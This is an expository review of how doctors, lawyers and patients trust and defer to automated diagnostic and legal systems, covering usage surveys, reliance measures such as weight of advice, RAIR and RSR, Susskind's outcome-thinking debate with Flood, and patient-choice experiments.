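# Deference to automated expert systems in medicine and law: trust, process and outcomes

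## Automated expert advice and what it means to defer to it

An automated expert system is software that gives a diagnosis, a risk estimate, a legal answer or a ruling of the kind a qualified professional would give. Such systems descend from the risk scores that doctors and parole boards calculated on paper in the twentieth century. For a long time, only professionals had access to these tools. Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, anyone with a phone can describe a rash or a dispute with a landlord and get a fluent answer in seconds. They can check the answer, ignore it or adopt it. They defer to it when they adopt it because of where it came from. Researchers in psychology, medicine, law and computer science have studied when people defer in this way and whether they are better off for it.

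### The systems and the people who consult them

The oldest of these systems are statistical scores, which combine facts about a person into one number using weights estimated from past cases. Hospital software can monitor a patient's electronic record for signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and alert staff when the estimated risk passes a threshold. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviews 140 studies of clinicians working with AI, including one that tracked how often a sepsis alert led to action. The legal counterpart is the recidivism score, an estimate of how likely a defendant is to offend again, which some American judges see before they decide on bail or a sentence.

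Classifiers sort images or documents into categories. A radiology program, for example, marks a suspected hip fracture on an X-ray. In a large lawsuit, lawyers label a sample of emails, and a classifier trained on that sample sorts millions of emails by whether they are probably relevant to the case.

Large language models (LLMs), the AI models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answer in sentences. CORA, a research system for dermatology, searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and writes an answer with links to its sources. A lawyer can ask an LLM whether a non-compete clause would hold up in a given state and get a memo that cites cases. Someone using a risk score must still decide what a 30% risk calls for, whereas an LLM usually supplies the conclusion too, as a colleague would, which leaves the user less to work out.

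How well people can check automated advice depends partly on who they are. A doctor or lawyer who consults a system has the training to check its output, at least in principle and given time, but a lay person who consults it directly often does not. A patient or client whose professional uses such a system sees only the professional's conclusion and may not know that software had a part in it. *Your doctor may already be using AI* (Handler, Nair and colleagues, 2026) reports that only one American in four is comfortable with a doctor using AI. Patients do not always tell their doctors about their own use either. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 30% of doctors thought that most of their patients were probably using AI, but only 8% said that most of their patients told them so.

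### How many professionals use AI

The same survey, of 1,692 US doctors in January and February 2026, reported that 81% of doctors use AI at work. That figure combines the 72% who named at least one use of AI in their own practice with another 9% who were unsure which uses their practice offered. The 72% is still a steep rise from 48% in 2024 and 38% in 2023. Much of this use is for reading and paperwork. Summaries of research and standards of care were the most common use, at 39% (13% in 2024), while 17% of doctors used AI to assist with diagnosis, up from 12%. The share of doctors who regularly compare a program's judgement about a particular patient with their own is therefore well below 81%, although doctors can also choose a patient's treatment based on a research summary.

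Doctors also use AI for questions outside their own expertise, where they are least able to check the answers. Newsroom America's *Study* (2026), which summarises a Harvard Gazette report, puts the number of doctors using AI at 556,200 and says that many ask it such questions. A dermatologist asking about a heart drug knows more than a patient would, but their ability to check the answer is closer to a patient's than to a cardiologist's.

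Surveys put the share of lawyers who use AI at work at between just under 70% and 99%, and most of these surveys come from companies that sell software or information to lawyers. LawNext's *AI Adoption Among Legal Professionals Has More Than Doubled in a Year* (2026) reports that nearly seven in ten of the more than 1,300 legal professionals surveyed by the software company 8am in autumn 2025 used generative AI for work, though most firms still had no formal AI policy or training. Bloomberg Law's *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (2026) is based on a survey of more than 700 lawyers. Law360's *What Attorneys Really Think About AI* (2026) reports that 47% of law-firm attorneys now use AI three or more times a week, up from 27% in 2025, and that legal research is among their main uses. Caixin's *律商联讯调研中国内地律师* (2026) covers a survey of lawyers in mainland China by the legal publisher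 LexisNexis, in which 406 of 411 respondents used AI at work and 45% used only general-purpose tools.

LexisNexis also surveyed 543 legal professionals in the United Kingdom in mid-2026. *Scaling up*, its report on the survey, puts use there at 94% and finds that concern about inaccurate output has, if anything, grown. Lawyers' attitudes are hard to describe with a single word like "trust", because they are using these systems more while worrying about them more.

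### Trust, reliance, deference and delegation

Trust is the belief that a source is dependable for a given task. Many researchers add that the person must have something to lose. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), for example, describes trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party. Reliance is acting on a source's output. Because trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, either can exist without the other.

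Deference is narrower than reliance. People defer when they adopt a source's answer in place of their own judgement because it came from that source. Suppose a program circles a spot on an X-ray, and the radiologist looks again and sees a fracture she had missed. She relied on the program to show her where to look, but she believes there is a fracture because she can now see it. If she had looked again, seen nothing, and still reported a fracture because the program had marked one, she would have deferred.

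A person who delegates hands over the decision itself. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) review 22 experiments on AI advice and distinguish delegation from the research they cover, in which the human gets advice, stays in control and makes the final decision. Hospitals do not always work that way. Strong and colleagues describe task-allocation systems that pass a case to a clinician only when human judgement seems likely to add something. In the cases the software keeps, no clinician forms a judgement that its answer could replace.

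These definitions can be hard to apply. For example, a doctor at the end of a shift may think that most sepsis alerts are false alarms. When one fires for a patient who looks well to her, she orders the tests because that takes one click, while dismissing the alert requires a written justification. She relies on the alert without trusting it. She also defers to it in a limited sense, since she acts on it against her own view of the patient. She does so because the hospital has given the alert authority, not because she believes it. One way to check is to ask whether she would have ordered tests for the same patient without the alert. If she would not have, then she ordered them because of the alert and not her own judgment.

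A doctor who decides from an X-ray that a hip is broken, and then learns that the program gives the same answer, has not relied on the program, because she would have given that answer without it. Someone auditing the hospital's records might nonetheless count their agreement as reliance. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) excludes such cases by defining reliance as the probability that a person chooses the AI's answer given that it differs from the human one. Agreement can still affect the doctor's work in ways that her answer does not show. For example, she may skip a second look at the rest of the film. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* cites earlier evidence that people scrutinise an AI's reasoning less when they agree with its conclusion.

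A patient who asks a chatbot whether two drugs are safe together usually has no way to check the answer. Patients defer to pharmacists for the same reason, so it would be odd to call deferring to the chatbot a failing. The patient can still assess the source by considering how well it has done on similar questions, who has tested it, and who is responsible for its mistakes. A patient who assesses the source well can still follow a wrong answer. If the patient asks a doctor who then asks the software, the patient defers to the doctor, who may be deferring to the software.

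Over-reliance means following wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. A well-known cause of over-reliance is automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice without enough checking or to miss what the system did not flag. Under-reliance has a well-known cause in algorithm aversion, a preference for a human over an algorithm that performs as well or better.

### Measuring deference

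Researchers cannot observe deference directly, so they compare the answer a participant gives alone with the answer the same participant gives after seeing advice. Psychologists call this set-up the judge–advisor system, with the participant as the judge. Twenty of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used this kind of sequence.

When the answer is a number, the usual measure is the weight of advice:

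weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose a doctor puts a patient's risk of stroke at 10%, a program puts it at 30%, and the doctor settles on 15%. The weight of advice is (15 − 10) / (30 − 10), or 0.25. A weight of 0 means that the doctor's estimate did not change, and a weight of 1 means that the doctor adopted the program's estimate. The measure is undefined when the doctor's first estimate already matches the program's, because the denominator is zero.

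People tend to move their estimates less than halfway towards the advice they receive. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. On average, people moved 32% of the way towards advisors whose description suggested low quality, 37% towards neutral ones and 48% towards those who sounded expert. Bailey and colleagues treat 50% as the rational weight, because averaging two independent estimates usually improves accuracy. That benchmark makes sense for two people who know about equally much, but not for a program that is far more accurate than its user, where the best weight may be close to 100%, or for one that is far less accurate.

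People with the same average weight can also use advice in quite different ways. Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024), in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, give the example of a person who ignores the advice 70% of the time and adopts it completely the other 30%. This person's mean weight is 0.3, though they never compromise. Earlier work that the paper discusses plotted all the weights and found peaks at 0, 0.5 and 1. In the paper's own experiment, 89 people estimated the mix of colours in a display with a machine's help, and averaging was the most common strategy. A doctor who always moves 30% of the way towards the program's answer is treating it as one more opinion, while a doctor with the same average who adopts the answer outright for three patients in ten may be deferring for those three.

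A shift towards the advice reflects more than trust. *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* finds that people's confidence in their own first answer also matters, so someone who doubts their own answer and someone who trusts the software could shift by the same amount.

The weight of advice also takes no account of whether the advice was right. In 2023, Max Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures that do, for questions with a correct answer. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is how often a person switches to the system's answer when the person was wrong at first and the system was right. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is how often a person keeps their own answer when they were right at first and the system was wrong. Both would be 100% for someone who could always tell good advice from bad. The measures exclude cases where the person's first answer matches the system's because, as *Biased Minds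 Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes, these reveal nothing about reliance.

An invented example shows why both measures are needed. A doctor judges 100 cases, first alone and then with a program's advice. She gets 60 right alone, and the program gets 80 right.

| Doctor's first answer | Program's advice | Cases | Doctor's final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 50 | 50 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 3 |
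| Wrong | Right | 30 | 24 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **100** | **77** |

In the 30 cases where she was wrong and the program right, she switched 24 times, so her RAIR is 24/30, or 80%. In the 10 cases where she was right and the program wrong, she kept her answer 3 times, so her RSR is 3/10, or 30%. Her accuracy rose from 60% to 77%, but a hospital that measured only accuracy would not see that she gave up seven of the ten correct answers that the program contradicted. She also ended up slightly less accurate than the program alone.

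A more stubborn colleague with the same first answers might switch in only 15 of the 30 cases and hold firm in 9 of the 10. That gives a RAIR of 50%, an RSR of 90% and a final accuracy of 74%. The colleague has lower average accuracy but is far better at catching the program's mistakes. The doctor who follows the program has the higher average because it can correct her in 30 cases and mislead her in only 10. The better the program, the more lopsided those numbers get, and the less a low RSR reduces average accuracy. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm the errors do, since abandoning seven correct diagnoses of cancer is more serious than abandoning seven of eczema.

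Real counts look less extreme. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered 16 dermatology questions each, first alone and then with CORA, which ran on the open-weight model Llama-4 Scout. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Over the 736 decisions, the physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and gave up 23 right ones. RAIR was 64.3% and RSR 64.6%, so they deferred selectively, whereas pure automation bias would have produced a high RAIR and an RSR near zero. They still gave up about a third of the correct answers that CORA contradicted. The RSR is based on only 48 cases, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 51% to 78%. This problem will get worse as systems become more accurate, because they will make fewer of the errors needed to measure whether physicians resist them.

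Many experiments do not report these measures. Of the 22 that Raees and Papangelis selected for review because they measured appropriate reliance, 16 reported final accuracy, but only 10 reported RAIR and 9 reported RSR. Twenty used lay participants or crowd workers (people paid to do small tasks online), many on tasks outside their expertise. The two-step design also makes people commit to an answer before they see any advice, whereas a clinician may see the recommendation first and never form an independent view.

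### When trust and behaviour separate

Trust only partly predicts reliance, so researchers cannot measure reliance with a questionnaire alone. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported more reliance on an AI system followed its recommendations more often, but the correlation was moderate (r = 0.425), and self-reported reliance accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. Love and colleagues cite some older studies that found a close link between stated trust and behaviour, and others that found so little that one team wrote of a "trust reliance paradox".

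Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) recruited 59 registered nurses and 9 physicians through a paid online panel in August and September 2025 for a pilot study, *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*. Each participant read 21 short fictional cases with a diagnosis and recommendation that the researchers had generated with GPT-4. Ten of the recommendations were right and eleven were deliberately wrong. Participants accepted or rejected each recommendation, then rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted it, how transparent they found it, and how likely they were to act on it. They learned whether it was correct only after rating it.

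Participants rated wrong recommendations an average of 0.77 points lower than right ones, after adjustment for case difficulty and other factors. Yet they accepted half of the wrong recommendations (374 of 748). They also failed to accept 112 of the 680 right ones, about one in six, although 26 of those were cases where time ran out, which the researchers counted as rejections.

Participants accepted about 84% of the right recommendations and 50% of the wrong ones, so their choices moved in the same direction as their trust ratings. The size of the drop in trust helps to explain why they still accepted half of the wrong ones. For a nurse with up to ten years of experience, on one of the easier cases, the statistical model gives a mildly favourable rating of about 4.8 for a right recommendation and 4.0, the neutral midpoint of the scale, for a wrong one. Participants could only accept or reject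 each recommendation, so even a neutral clinician had to pick one. Many clinical systems force a similar choice.

The 50% figure does not measure how often nurses or doctors follow bad advice at work. More than half of the study's recommendations were wrong, nurses do not ordinarily make all of these diagnoses on their own, and there were no patients to harm. The study also has no unaided first answers, so nobody can compute RAIR or RSR from it, and some participants who accepted a wrong diagnosis may have reached the same one themselves. Choudhury and colleagues acknowledge these limits and do not claim that individual participants recognised an error and then accepted it anyway. They found that participants as a group rated wrong advice lower but still accepted half of it.

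That is a problem for much of the existing evidence on clinicians. Of the 140 studies that Strong and colleagues reviewed, 57 measured trust, 41 of them by self-report.

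## Whether people want the expert's process or only the outcome

Measures such as RAIR and RSR score people by whether they end up with the right answer. That makes less sense if people care about how they get an answer from a doctor or lawyer as well as whether it is right. Richard Susskind, a British legal scholar who has advised the Lord Chief Justice of England and Wales on technology, argues that results are nearly all people want.

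### Susskind's argument

In 2017 Susskind told two thousand neurosurgeons that patients really want health, not neurosurgeons, and that neurosurgeons are currently the best way to get it for certain problems. *AI, work and 'outcome-thinking'* (Susskind, 2018) extends the point to every profession. He writes that litigants want a fair and final resolution of their disputes rather than courts, and that taxpayers want their figures sent to the authorities in the right form. Fifty million Americans were already using online tools to do this.

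These examples support his first premise, that clients value professionals for the results they bring. His second premise is that other means can deliver the same results, even if they look nothing like the professional's work. No robot could stand up in court and give a closing speech, but that does little to protect advocates if the parties can get a binding decision by sending their evidence and arguments to a judge electronically.

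In *The Future of the Professions*, Richard Susskind and his son Daniel, an economist, defend this second premise at more length (Susskind and Susskind, 2018). They use "AI Fallacy" for the belief that a machine can match experts only by copying how experts think. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could consider up to 330 million moves a second, while a great human player explores about 100 in a turn. Professionals often reply that their work takes judgement, which no machine has. The Susskinds respond that judgement is a way of handling uncertainty, which they think machines can often do better because they can draw on far more cases. Rose (2026), in *Susskind*, quotes a recent version of this response, in which Richard Susskind compares asking whether AI can make judgements to asking "whether submarines can swim".

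The third premise is that people will switch to the new means when they are reliably better, cheaper, quicker or more convenient. Susskind also thinks people should be free to switch. He cites Adam Smith's view that production exists for the sake of consumption, and asks whether we would limit the use of an affordable vaccine that prevented all cancers to protect the livelihood and self-esteem of oncologists. He expects us to say no, and to phase out oncology as sensitively as we can.

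The cancer vaccine example shows that a profession should not survive just for the benefit of its members, but not that patients are indifferent to how doctors treat them. If nobody gets cancer, nobody has a diagnosis to understand or a treatment to agree to, so the example leaves out the situations in which a patient might care about process.

Predicting that people will switch to automated systems is also different from judging that they should, because they might reject a system that would serve them better or adopt one that would serve them worse.

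### Process-thinkers, outcome-thinkers and three limits

In his 2025 book *How to Think About AI*, Susskind distinguishes process-thinkers, who are interested in how a system works, from outcome-thinkers, who are interested in what it achieves. According to a summary on the Open Legal Blog Archive, his examples are the linguist Noam Chomsky, a process-thinker who saw little worth in AI, and the former US secretary of state Henry Kissinger, an outcome-thinker who was deeply impressed by it. In an interview with Marr (2025), *AI Could Reshape Humanity And We Have No Plan For It*, Susskind classes the claim that machines can't be creative or exercise judgement as process-thinking. In a Law Gazette review of the book, also titled *How to Think About AI*, Cross suspects that most lawyers are process-thinkers, arguing that a little technical knowledge, such as the idea that generative AI only predicts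 text, helps them conclude that it will never replace them.

This division concerns how the machine reaches its answer, but a client may also care about the process they go through themselves. A patient who cares only about an AI's outcomes can believe that software diagnoses skin cancer better than any dermatologist and still want to talk the diagnosis over with someone.

Susskind concedes three limits to outcome-thinking in the 2018 essay. Some working practices might be valuable in themselves, although he struggles to find examples and doesn't generally accept the courtroom as one. A new way of delivering results must also be sustainable, and it may depend on parts of the old system, as a program that learns from doctors' notes depends on doctors continuing to write them. Finally, clients may want something other than what they need, because people who lack expertise may not know what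 is best for them.

He calls these limits "peripheral" to his main point, but Rose reports that he now sees criminal law as a possible example of the first, because society may regard human involvement in it as "intrinsically important". The gap between wants and needs is also a bigger problem for his argument than he allows, since it affects how clients would ever find out that a new system was better.

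### Three reasons to care about process

People can care about process as evidence of a good result, as part of the result, or for its own sake. Susskind's argument addresses some of these reasons better than others.

The expert's process matters as evidence of quality when clients can't judge the result directly. Economists distinguish goods by when buyers learn their quality. In *The Economics of Credence Goods*, Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter give clothes as an example of a search good, which buyers can inspect before they pay, and wine as an example of an experience good, which buyers can judge once they drink it. Medical and legal advice are usually credence goods. In *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) define these as goods and services where the expert knows more than the consumer about the quality the consumer needs.

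People often can't tell how good an expert's service was even after they see the outcome. A patient who feels better within a week of taking an antibiotic might have recovered just as fast without it. A client who settles a claim for £20,000 never learns what a different lawyer would have got, or what would have happened at trial. Experts can take advantage of this by providing too much treatment, providing too little, or charging for work they didn't do. So patients and clients judge experts by what they can observe, such as whether the doctor asked about their other medicines or whether the lawyer read the contract before giving an opinion on it.

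This makes Susskind's third premise less secure. Clients can see that a system is cheaper and quicker, but they often can't tell whether its advice is any good, so most of them could switch to worse advice without noticing. Susskind requires the new service to be "demonstrably" better, but someone other than the client must demonstrate this. That is easier with software, because one program handles thousands of cases and testers can count its mistakes, while few patients could get a similar count for their own doctor.

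Process can also be part of the outcome. A patient who understands her diagnosis knows which symptoms should bring her back, and she can refuse an operation that she doesn't think is worth the risk. A surgeon who operates without her consent wrongs her even if the operation works. Pasquale, in *Professional Judgment in an Era of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, argues that medicine treats some of its practices as part of good care itself and not merely as means to it. He points out that people may not agree on what counts as a "cure" in psychotherapy, or on whether someone with a slight ache should live with it, try a drug or do physical therapy. More data about aches would reduce the uncertainty that the Susskinds have in mind, but it wouldn't settle how much a particular patient minds the pain or dislikes taking pills.

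Susskind can accept all of this by adding understanding and consent to the list of outcomes. He already does something similar in his example of the litigants, since whether a dispute is resolved "fairly" depends partly on how the court handles it. But if everything clients value about a process counts as an outcome, the claim that clients want outcomes is trivially true, and we can't infer from it whether they would give up the consultation. The disagreement is then about which of these outcomes software can deliver.

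Finally, someone might value a process for its own sake. They might think that a human judge should decide whether a person goes to prison, even if software would pass the same sentence and explain it just as well. Some legal theories of participation support this view. Susskind and Susskind themselves ask whether we would be comfortable with systems that pass life sentences or decide to turn off life support. People other than the client may also value the process. In 2016 the Good Project, a research group that studies professional ethics, published *Revisiting the Arguments of Richard and Daniel Susskind*, which describes the true professional as a remarkable human achievement. A patient in pain may not share that concern, even if they would be sorry to see such professionals disappear.

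### Two clinics

Suppose two clinics diagnose persistent stomach pain for the same fee. A regulator that everyone trusts has followed up thousands of patients and found that both clinics get the diagnosis right 90% of the time. At the first, the patient fills in a form and has a scan, and seconds later software gives a diagnosis and a treatment without giving reasons. At the second, a doctor spends half an hour asking questions, explaining the diagnosis and discussing the options.

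Here the process has little value as evidence, because the regulator has already supplied better evidence. Seeing the process might still help patients tell which diagnoses to doubt. Suppose that out of every 100 patients, the doctor is confident about 70 and right about 69 of them. The doctor is openly unsure about the other 30 and right about 21. The doctor is still right about 90 of the 100, but the 30 know that they should get a second opinion. The sealed verdict leaves all 100 equally confident. The first clinic could fix this without a consultation, though, by printing a reliable probability beside each diagnosis.

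Patients who see understanding and consent as part of the outcome will prefer the second clinic, unless they are in a hurry. Patients who value a human consultation for its own sake will also prefer it, so we can't tell a patient's reason from their choice alone. Adding a program to the first clinic that explains the diagnosis and answers questions for as long as the patient likes would help separate the two groups. Patients who mainly wanted to understand the diagnosis may then go there and save half an hour. Those who still prefer the doctor either value human involvement in itself or want something the program doesn't provide, such as the feeling that another person takes their pain seriously.

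If the first clinic's accuracy rises to 95%, patients who choose the consultation accept an extra one-in-twenty chance of a wrong diagnosis. That may be reasonable for the sake of a proper conversation if a mistake would mean another fortnight of indigestion, but far fewer people would accept the risk if it would mean a missed cancer. People who value the process for its own sake face the same trade-off, although some may refuse to trade the process for accuracy at all, as with the prison sentence. At 99% against 60%, almost everyone would take the sealed verdict. Susskind's vaccine is an extreme case of this sort, so we can't learn much from it about how people would choose at 95% against 90%.

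If a consultation is more accurate than a verdict alone, the verdict's only advantages are speed and cost. For many people, cost decides the matter. Susskind and Susskind stress that most people can't afford first-rate professionals, or sometimes any professional. For them, the alternative to a verdict alone may be no advice, so even a rather inaccurate system could be worth using if its mistakes do less harm than going without.

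Suppose instead that the regulator publishes nothing, so nobody knows how accurate either clinic is. Process now matters most as evidence of accuracy, because patients have little else to judge by. They can notice that the doctor at the second clinic never asked what drugs they take, but they have nothing to assess at the first.

A consultation can also bring out facts that the client didn't know were relevant. *Impact of AI on people seeking justice "not being measured"* (Jones, 2026) reports that Holli Sargeant of Cambridge University analysed more than 3,800 questions that over 1,000 people had put to a legal tool running on GPT-4, and found that 70% of the questions gave no facts about the person's situation. A lawyer who heard "can my landlord evict me?" would ask about the lease and the notice, whereas a system that answers the question as typed has to guess. Because the finding concerns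 how people ask, a newer model would receive the same kind of questions, but it could ask for the missing facts before answering. Software that does this provides some of the expert's process as well as an outcome.

An expert's process is imperfect evidence that the advice is right, however. A careful doctor can be wrong, and a charming one can persuade a patient to have an unnecessary operation. LLMs can also write plausible reasons for wrong answers. A patient who chooses the clinic with the better explanations may therefore not get better care.

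Much of the legal technology now in use is like the clinics without published figures. In *Artificial intelligence and justice*, a 2026 review for the Nuffield Foundation, a British research charity, Sargeant mapped 45 AI tools in use or in development in the UK justice system. Only seven had any public evaluation, according to the foundation's *AI rollout in UK justice system is outpacing scrutiny, new report warns*. Sargeant found no study in a UK justice setting of how AI affected the people whose cases it had helped to sort, advise on or decide. She adds that legal data rarely contains ground truth, an independent record of the right answer. For some legal questions, then, a regulator may be unable to obtain the 90% figure.

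### Flood's objection

John Flood, a professor of law and society at Griffith University in Australia, thinks Susskind misunderstands what professions are. In *Are professions merely a set of outcomes*, Flood (2018) accepts that outcomes matter and cites medical checklists as a change that improved them. But he argues that work also carries values, culture and social meaning. People who choose social work over private equity are choosing a set of values, and surgeons and internists have distinct traditions that grew out of different histories. He warns that measuring professional work only by its results will strip it of meaning and make it hard to attract good people.

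Susskind's essay already says that he favours the interests of patients over doctors and of clients over lawyers, so he has an obvious reply. If software cured more people, the loss of meaningful careers in medicine would matter, but it would be a weak reason to leave patients ill. Flood's point about recruitment is harder to dismiss because it also concerns patients' interests. If talented people stop becoming doctors before software can do everything that doctors do, patients will suffer. Susskind requires new methods to be sustainable, so he would probably agree that this problem matters but disagree about how long it would last.

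Flood also argues that Susskind neglects the trusted adviser. He writes that such people in a way "don't deliver outcomes". They offer interpretations, make connections and come up with unexpected ideas, which they can do because they have a broader view of the world than their clients. For example, a woman might ask a divorce lawyer to get her the house, then realise after an hour's conversation that she wants her children to stay at their school, and that a cheaper flat nearby would do. The conversation has changed her goal, so a system that efficiently won her the house would have served her badly.

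The Susskinds answer the general point about trusted advisers in the preface to the 2017 paperback of their book, which Legal Futures' *Clients are drawn to the advice more than the adviser, says Susskind* quotes. They accept that people can give each other great comfort, but say that many clients want a reliable solution rather than an adviser as such, and that a very good online service with an "unimpeachable" brand would offer its own reassurance. This is a fair answer for clients who know what they want, but a weaker one for the woman in the example, who would have trusted the brand and asked it for the wrong thing. A brand is also another piece of indirect evidence, of the kind people use when they can't judge the advice for themselves.

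A reader of Flood's blog suggested that a lawyer's value might lie in helping the client make better decisions, which is itself a way of solving problems. Flood welcomed the comment. If he accepts that description, a trusted adviser does deliver an outcome, and he and Susskind mainly disagree about whether software could deliver it too. An LLM that asked the woman why she wanted the house might lead her to the same flat.

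### What each view predicts

If Susskind is right, people will keep their doctors and lawyers until an automated system is demonstrably better or cheaper, except perhaps in criminal trials. If Flood is right, the choice will depend on the problem. People with a well-defined task, such as filing a tax return, will use software, while people who are unsure what they want will keep paying for advisers.

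The three reasons for valuing process lead to different predictions about what would change people's minds. People who use the process as evidence of accuracy should switch to the software when someone they trust publishes good accuracy figures for it. Better figures alone may not persuade people who want to understand and consent, but a system that gives clear explanations might. People who value human involvement for its own sake should still choose the professional when the software is equally accurate and its explanations are equally good, and some should accept a less accurate professional.

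Sales figures can't easily show whether clients want a lawyer's involvement for its own sake or as evidence of quality. In a 2025 article in the Law Gazette, the online legal company Lawpath says that it struggled to sell a service without lawyers and succeeded once it combined software with human advice. Lawpath sells that combination, so it has an interest in the conclusion. It also says that clients most want a trusted expert's reassurance in areas they don't understand, as we would expect if they were treating the lawyer as evidence of quality. But clients who thought the software was less accurate would have bought the same package as clients who wanted a lawyer regardless of accuracy. In experiments, researchers can separate the two motives by telling people how accurate each option is before they choose.

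## How patients choose between a doctor and an automated system

When a doctor and a program are equally accurate, people tend to prefer the doctor. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019) tested this preference in a series of experiments in *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*. In the first, they offered people a free stress diagnosis, telling one group that a human would make it and another that a computer would. They stated the same accuracy for both. In the human group, 40% enrolled, compared with 26% in the computer group. Each participant heard about only one option, so nobody chose between a human and a computer.

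In later experiments, participants would pay more to switch from a computer to a comparable human than to switch the other way. In three further studies, participants compared two providers of skin cancer screening, emergency triage or a pacemaker implant. The first was always human, and the second was either another human or a computer. The researchers varied how much better the second performed. Participants preferred the better provider less strongly when it was a computer.

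In another experiment, participants chose repeatedly among three providers that differed in type, accuracy (81%, 84% or 87%) and price ($20, $40 or $60). Researchers can use such choices to estimate each feature's utility, meaning how much it adds to an option's appeal. Being automated had an average utility of −29.8, with a standard deviation of 52.2. The spread is much larger than the average, so participants disagreed widely, and some probably preferred the machine.

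### Uniqueness neglect

Longoni and colleagues think people resist medical AI because of uniqueness neglect, the worry that a system will overlook what is particular to their own case. They found that people who saw themselves as more unique resisted more. The resistance disappeared when the researchers described the AI's care as personalised, when participants were choosing for someone else, or when the AI only supported a human who made the decision.

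The result about choosing for someone else is the most revealing, because people who thought computers were just bad at medicine would want a human doctor for a stranger too. The result about supporting a human is weaker evidence for uniqueness neglect, because people might want a human to make the decision for other reasons, such as having someone to blame if it goes wrong.

Patients sometimes have good reason to worry about uniqueness neglect, the failure of an automated system to account for what is unusual about them. Suppose a program diagnoses 95% of typical patients and 70% of unusual ones correctly, and one patient in five is unusual. Its overall accuracy is 90%. A doctor who is right 85% of the time for both groups is less accurate overall but more accurate for unusual patients. A patient with a rare disease may have good reason to think they are in that group. Most people don't,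 and if everyone in the example chose the doctor, typical patients' risk of a wrong diagnosis would triple from 5% to 15%.

A later meta-analysis, which MIT Sloan describes, similarly found that people are more likely to prefer AI when they think that it is more capable than a human and that the decision doesn't need personalisation. If either condition fails, they prefer the human. Medical decisions often don't meet the second condition, because patients tend to feel that a doctor has to understand their circumstances even when the task is to classify a photograph of a mole.

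### Whether better accuracy makes up for the missing doctor

Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Algorithm aversion is too often presented as though it were non-compensatory*, argue that the 2019 paper's data show patients accepting a computer that outperforms a doctor, although some readers took the paper to mean that they refuse one. In the studies of skin cancer, triage and pacemakers, participants rated their preference on a seven-point scale on which 4 meant indifference and higher ratings favored the computer. When the computer was more accurate than the human, average ratings ranged from about 4.6 to 6.0. Participants liked a superior computer less than a superior human, but they still preferred it to an inferior human.

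The dispute is about whether people's choice is compensatory, meaning that a strength in one feature can make up for a weakness in another, or non-compensatory, meaning that one feature determines the choice. Accepting a longer commute for a cheaper flat is a compensatory choice. In *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute*, Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2020) reply that they always regarded the choice as compensatory and thought this was obvious. Pezzo and Beckstead answer that it can't have been obvious, because none of the 25 or more papers they knew of that cited the 2019 work mentioned that the resistance appeared when accuracy was equal. A few cited it as evidence that people reject AI even when it is more accurate.

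The two sides agree that a large enough advantage in accuracy can win patients over, but they don't know how large it has to be. Longoni and colleagues point out that the type of provider mattered most in their trade-off experiment, while accuracy mattered almost as much and price far less. Pezzo and Beckstead object that the experiment can't show whether participants would choose an 87% accurate computer over an 81% accurate human, because each participant responded to only 7 of the 18 possible combinations.

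Pezzo and Beckstead also note that a patient concerned about uniqueness neglect can believe that a program is right for 90% of people and still doubt that it will be right for them, so a published accuracy figure may not change their choice. This complicates the test that the two clinics suggested. Someone who keeps choosing the doctor after a trusted regulator has published the program's accuracy might value human involvement for its own sake, or might care only about accuracy and think that the regulator's figure doesn't apply to them. To tell these patients apart, researchers would have to give each patient accuracy figures for similar people, not only for patients in general.

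### The 2026 conjoint experiment

In *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026) describe a conjoint experiment they ran with 3,000 US adults between December 2024 and January 2025. In this kind of experiment, researchers randomly vary the features of the options people choose between, so they can measure how much each feature affects the choice without asking people to explain it. Respondents imagined having a rash that could be dry skin, psoriasis or scabies, and going to a clinic where a booth would photograph it and an AI model would give an initial diagnosis. They then saw six pairs of visits to this clinic and picked the visit they preferred from each pair.

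The visits differed in six ways: the AI's performance, its training data, whether a clinician was present, and whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the Mayo Clinic or the local hospital had approved the AI. The table shows how much each feature changed, on average, the probability that respondents chose a visit.

| Feature | Compared with | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| AI better than a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | 32.5 |
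| AI as good as a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | 24.8 |
| AI as good as a general practitioner | AI worse than a general practitioner | 19.1 |
| Clinician present | No clinician | 18.4 |
| Representative training data | No information about the data | 11.9 |
| FDA approval | No approval | 11.1 |
| Mayo Clinic certification | No certification | 11.1 |
| Local hospital certification | No certification | 7.8 |

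Respondents chose one visit from each pair, and about half of all visits included a clinician. An effect of 18.4 points therefore means they chose visits with a clinician about 59% of the time and visits without one about 41% of the time. The clinician's presence mattered, but many people chose a visit without one when it had other advantages.

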